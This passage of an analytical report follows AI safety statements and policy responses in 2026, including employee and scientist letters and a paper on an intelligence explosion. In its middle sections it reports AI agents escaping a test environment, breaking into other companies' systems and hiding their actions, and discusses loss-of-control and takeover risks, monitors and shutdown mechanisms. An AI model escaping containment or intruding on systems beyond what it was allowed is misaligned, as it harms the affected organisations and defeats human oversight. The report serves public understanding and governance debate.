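The loudest objection came from people who want faster AI development. Dawn reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the institute's work as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. This criticism concerns the institute's aims, so recruiting a broader range of signers does not address it. Tegmark replied that the declaration acknowledges AI's "incredible opportunities" and offers an alternative to a race to replace people.

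A more awkward suspicion, that the safety community is borrowing other people's causes, gets some support from the history of Humans First, one of the endorsers. *From effective altruists to MAGA*, in the Washington Examiner, begins its account in a New York church hall in March 2026, with Allen representing the right. One of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the anti-Trump climate group Sunrise Movement and listed on the New Orleans page as a strategist at the Center for AI Safety. A month later Humans First, under a former Tea Party organizer, presented itself as a group of conservatives fighting for an "America First AI policy". Spitfire News had already observed that the group called itself nonpartisan at a Manhattan town hall while its social media accounts were full of Trump supporters.

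The episode shows how hard it is to turn a shared list into a shared organization, since a group that wants members and donations has to sound like one side or the other. It doesn't show that the declaration's organizers were insincere. Allen had told Nguyen that nobody can "engineer" a pro-human movement, only inspire one, but the Future of Life Institute was spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in five states, including Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign doesn't prove bad faith either, but it makes the movement harder to present as spontaneous.

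Another objection is that the declaration's list is too long. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a menu of 30 interventions would dilute the message, and the declaration has 33. Members of Congress can learn from it that voters of both parties distrust AI companies, but not whether to begin with off-switches, chatbots for children or antitrust law. The Red Lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence each ask for only one thing.

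Weingarten answered that the declaration is meant to hold a coalition together and that bills come later. The teachers' union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, she said, but with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents it could make them nervous. "And you start with a statement of principles," she told Nguyen. Javorsky added that the poll had confirmed that ordinary people agreed with the principles. Neither explained how the coalition would choose among its 33 demands if a lawmaker offered to pass only two. Nguyen also pointed out that the institute's charitable status bars it from campaigning for candidates in the midterm elections, where its allies on the left and right would mostly be voting against each other.

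## July to December 2026: scientists' statements after AI agents broke out of tests

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that some of their models had also entered outside organizations' systems during tests, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

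After that summer, people who warned about loss of control could cite a real victim as well as the arguments and laboratory tests they had relied on before. In September a coalition of scientists, lawmakers and civil society groups met on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly and called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Speakers there argued that loss of control was already happening, according to an EFE report in El Cronista. Two of them, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, attributed the absence of a major catastrophe to luck or to the agents' narrow goals.

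The evidence is more limited than "already under way" suggests. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that testers had deliberately removed safeguards in all of these incidents. OpenAI could also still stop its own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to pause training. The incidents show that agents can escape human control for a time, but not that people would be unable to regain it. Still, an ethics researcher who had asked for a documented case now had one.

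### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers want the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the most advanced work.

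The signers wanted the ability to slow down if needed, according to The Decoder, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. A government that agrees to limit its companies has to know whether rival governments are doing the same, and nobody has a reliable way to check. Jason Wolfe, a signer from OpenAI, wanted to start with openness inside the United States about training, internal use of new models and the pace of progress, then build ways to verify an international agreement.

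On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's had signed on the first day. These are large shares for a single day, but they do not show what most employees think.

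Few people from these companies had signed the pause letter in 2023, and the extinction statement that their bosses signed that May contained no demand. In 2026 executives did sign a demand, but it was addressed to others. Meredith Whittaker had mocked the executives of 2023 for begging others to stop them, and her complaint still partly applies. The signers of 2026 can answer that one company cannot set the pace of an international race. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle, since it may stop competitors from agreeing to slow down.

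Five weeks after employees asked a government to act, state lawmakers asked their employers to act. On September 4, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote to the companies, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to organize coordinated efforts to pace development, which they called "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe."

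The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" made the same request but disagreed about nearly everything else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate a slowdown "to survive". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to many superintelligent systems living alongside people. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. This is an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas recommended, except that all the signers work in the same industry.

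Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the statement clause by clause as evasive. The signers open by saying that AI could help create a better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilization somewhere between 2 percent and more than 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed this way about a bridge would close it. He objected most sharply to the words "to realize AI's potential", because they imply that AI is good and needs only a little extra care. He thought "address emerging risks" was stronger than the phrases about security and oversight that follow it, but ambiguous. He suspected that the public would think of test environments that need better security, while many signers meant machines that could displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible and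 thought this was right, because a plainer text would have attracted fewer and less important signers.

"Pacing the Frontier" names no present harm, so concern for bias or privacy cannot have diluted its treatment of misalignment. Its drafters softened the account of catastrophe to accommodate signers who shared their concern but not their estimate of the risk. Leaving out present harms does not automatically make a statement more precise. It gives drafters room for precision, but these drafters used that room to bring in more senior people.

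The break-in probably helped the statement get attention, but it does not appear in the text, and the idea was older. Anthropic said its own research, published a month earlier, had pointed to the need for such tools.

### A paper on AI that speeds up its own development

Two months later, on September 28, a group of researchers explained the reasoning behind that fear in more detail in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). The group had 22 members, according to Jeong (2026) in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a report by the Korean news site iNews24. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta and had helped write the *Science* paper of 2024. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, as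 InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes, so the paper does not bind their employers.

An "intelligence explosion" here means that years of AI progress happen in months or less. The argument has three steps:

1. AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.
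2. Companies can copy these systems and run the copies side by side. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions.
3. The enlarged workforce builds better systems, which do the next round of research faster still.

Each step could fail. Hinton, Bengio and their coauthors accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the process, but they think preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome these obstacles. The figures for the first step come from a company reporting on itself, and a system that finishes a quarter of the work under supervision may be far from able to choose which research is worth doing.

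They sort the dangers into three groups. First, AI capabilities might advance faster than society can adapt, leading to AI-assisted pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and upheaval in the labor market. Second, people might lose oversight of automated research, allowing powerful systems to escape human control permanently. Third, one company or country might turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, weakening the checks on its power. The prospect of such an advantage could itself start an international conflict. Jeong reports that the most extreme outcome they foresee is human extinction.

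Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", the text by Hinton, Bengio and their coauthors mentions jobs and concentrated power. The AI ethics community is also concerned with both, but the text treats them as consequences of a future acceleration and does not address present cases, such as a worker whom a scheduling program has just dismissed. A labor union could find something to support in it, as unions did in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but only on future harms.

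The proposals are much more specific than the July request. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026), which draws on a report in *The Guardian*, lists three priorities. The first is openness about progress, for which the researchers want auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities grow, how companies divide their research spending, and where they let AI make high-stakes decisions. The second is limiting the pace, for which they suggest safety requirements, caps on capability growth, and monitors who can halt risky experiments. The third is preparing for an explosion that happens anyway, which includes emergency plans for a labor-market shock.

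Officials could already turn the reporting list into a form. The cap on growth would be much harder to put into practice, because regulators would need an agreed measure of capability, and companies would learn to raise or lower their scores on it when it suited them.

### The October letter on containment and records

On October 13, scientists published an open letter about the break-ins. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) reports 463 signers from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* (2026) reports 350 from 31 countries, so the list was probably still growing when reporters first saw it.

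The signers make three requests. Organizations that build, use or test AI capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once and "initially default to air gapping" such models, which means keeping the computers they run on off every outside network. Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for giving models internet access more safely and to track containment failures. Companies must report each failure to that body, which would eventually make the failures public.

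In BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that the drafters talked with people in both the AI and security communities. That may explain why the drafters call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, 2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the statement, said that cutting the test environment off from the internet could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. He compared the proposed body to the independent investigators who study air accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them.

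People with opposite views of AI can therefore sign for different reasons. A security engineer may think the companies were careless, and a safety researcher may think that agents which hide their actions are an early form of something worse, but both want the isolation and the records. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. His diagnosis is close to the letter's own criticism of the companies, but CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that he did not sign. Perhaps agreeing on practical steps was not enough for him, or he objected to the international body.

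The scientists' default also conflicts with an August letter from industry, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and others called for stronger cyber defense. They asked companies to share threat intelligence, governments to fund defenders, and AI developers to give defenders access to their most capable models during major attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's published version urges leaders to "put cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders". A hospital under attack needs a model that can reach its network, but the October signers want such models offline until standards exist, so the two positions are compatible only if the standards arrive quickly.

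The letter addresses both present harms and catastrophic risk. AI agents have already done damage by entering a company's servers without authorization, although this happened during testing and not in ordinary use. The signers worry about what comes next, particularly far worse attacks on critical infrastructure. But their request would change what companies do now, which the pause letter's critics had demanded without success.

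The proposed records would cover only failures of containment. A broader register is possible, because people already count many kinds of AI incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the OECD's incident monitor and reports a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 percent involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Some of the rise must come from wider use of AI and more reporting about it. A discriminatory hiring system and an escaped agent could fit in the same register, but a body that had to record both would need investigators for both and would probably take longer to start.

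| Text | Signers | Main demand | Harms it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | About 1,200 employees of AI companies | U.S. support for international tools to pace AI development | Loss of control, in general terms; no present harm |
| Paper on an intelligence explosion (September) | 22 researchers, several from AI companies | Auditors in companies, compulsory reports, power to halt experiments | Loss of control, pandemics, concentrated power; job losses as a future effect |
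| Letter on containment (October) | 463 experts from 34 countries | Isolation by default, an international body, public incident records | Break-ins by AI agents, and future attacks on infrastructure |

### The UN panel and the case against shouting

The United Nations already had a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The UN chose its members in February 2026. The panel is meant to improve scientific understanding of AI and supply evidence for UN debates, and its mandate doesn't prioritize either present harms or catastrophic risk. Bengio co-chairs the panel.

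Panel members appeared in New York on September 21, two weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". When asked about such statements, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that scientists should establish what they know and that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Her employer builds frontier models and gains if the public is calm, so her advice needs the same scrutiny that critics apply to executives who warn about AI's dangers.

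At the same event, Maria Ressa, the investigative journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, objected that people are told either that the risk is existential and everything will die, or that it "doesn't really matter". She thought the truth was far more nuanced. Jackson (2025) reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* that Ressa signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so she does not dismiss extreme risk. Her complaint that the debate leaves no room for serious harms short of extinction is one of the better arguments for joint statements.

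Bengio warned people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which experts still dispute. He added that the trouble with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". He still held his own position. The paper on an intelligence explosion that he had helped write came out a week later, and he signed the October letter. The paper mostly meets his standard because it lists what might prevent the explosion, which one-sentence statements about extinction are too short to do.

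### How people concerned with present harms responded

The argument that warnings about catastrophic risk distract from present harms came back with the new warnings. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* (2026) reported it, with damage to people's mental health among the neglected harms. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets an amount of media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Critics in 2023 had usually left that premise unstated.

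The premise that warnings of extinction take a large share of attention is now easier to believe, because Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within a week. A year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had found little public interest in the subject. The premise that companies gain from these warnings because a distant danger costs them nothing is now weaker, since OpenAI paused training and the October signers want costly changes to tests already in progress. No one has measured whether bias and misinformation lost attention as a result.

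Some analysts without a stake in the industry shared the concern. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that people are right to sense danger, and that next time vague instructions might send a swarm of agents against hospitals. Her example doesn't require superintelligence, and someone who works on patients' rights could take it as seriously as a misalignment expert would.

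Some politicians known for other causes also called for limits on AI. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career on wages and healthcare, called for humans to bring AI under control. He and Representative Greg Casar proposed halting advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety limits, and permanently banning systems that surpass human intelligence. Their proposal went further than anything the company employees had requested, though it doesn't prove that the break-ins changed Sanders's mind.

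Changes of position among AI ethics researchers are harder to find. Only employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier", so a researcher's absence from that list doesn't show where they stand. Reporters singled out Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lie and Walsh from the October letter. All five are computer scientists, and none is known mainly for documenting discrimination, though others among the more than 400 signers may be. The clearest public shift came from inside the industry. Altman, whom Axios described as a leading proponent of acceleration, said after the breach that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

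### What governments did

Governments also acted in these months, but the dates give little reason to credit the statements. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on a White House accord on September 29, one day after the paper on an intelligence explosion and two weeks before the letter on containment. The letter cannot have caused the accord, and the paper almost certainly did not. "Pacing the Frontier" came early enough to have influenced it, but so did the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and a September 12 essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace and for outside evaluators inside the companies.

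The companies promised safeguards to ensure that models work as intended, and to find and correct problems quickly, according to ekriti.gr, which quotes a description of the text as "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. The October signers argued that such voluntary commitments are not enough.

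Trump had rejected new guardrails two weeks before the accord, blaming a "SICK conspiracy" for voters' hostility to data centers and their concern about frontier models. At the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation. Yet on September 25, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. This comes closest to the international effort the company employees had requested. It is a promise to talk, and nobody has said it will produce tools for pacing development. The incidents probably did more than the petition to bring it about, since the channel addresses a problem both governments had just seen.

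France had kept loss of control over AI out of the Paris summit's statement in 2025. In September 2026 it convened a Security Council session at which Altman and Amodei said that no state or company could manage the risks alone. The same week, President Macron and Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, led a separate joint initiative at the United Nations to shield minors from algorithms.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to turn off advanced models and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. About two weeks before the scientists published their letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an idea similar to theirs, an international "technology stability board" with incident reporting. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said days before the letter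 that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

The statements of 2026 came more quickly than the joint texts of the previous year. The employees published theirs a week after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the Pro-Human AI Declaration had taken several workshops and a three-day meeting to draft. The scientists' October demands were also more precise than the Red Lines call, whose organizers had left others to define the red lines. The scientists had the further advantage that the companies themselves had admitted the failures. A government that had signed the New Delhi Declaration in February without mentioning risk could not easily dismiss a break-in as speculation in September.

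The two approaches have so far met the same obstacle to binding rules, American opposition. When the Red Lines call appeared in September 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged it unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of that opposition. Trump's speech to the General Assembly a year later confirmed that the opposition remained, about three months before the signers' deadline.
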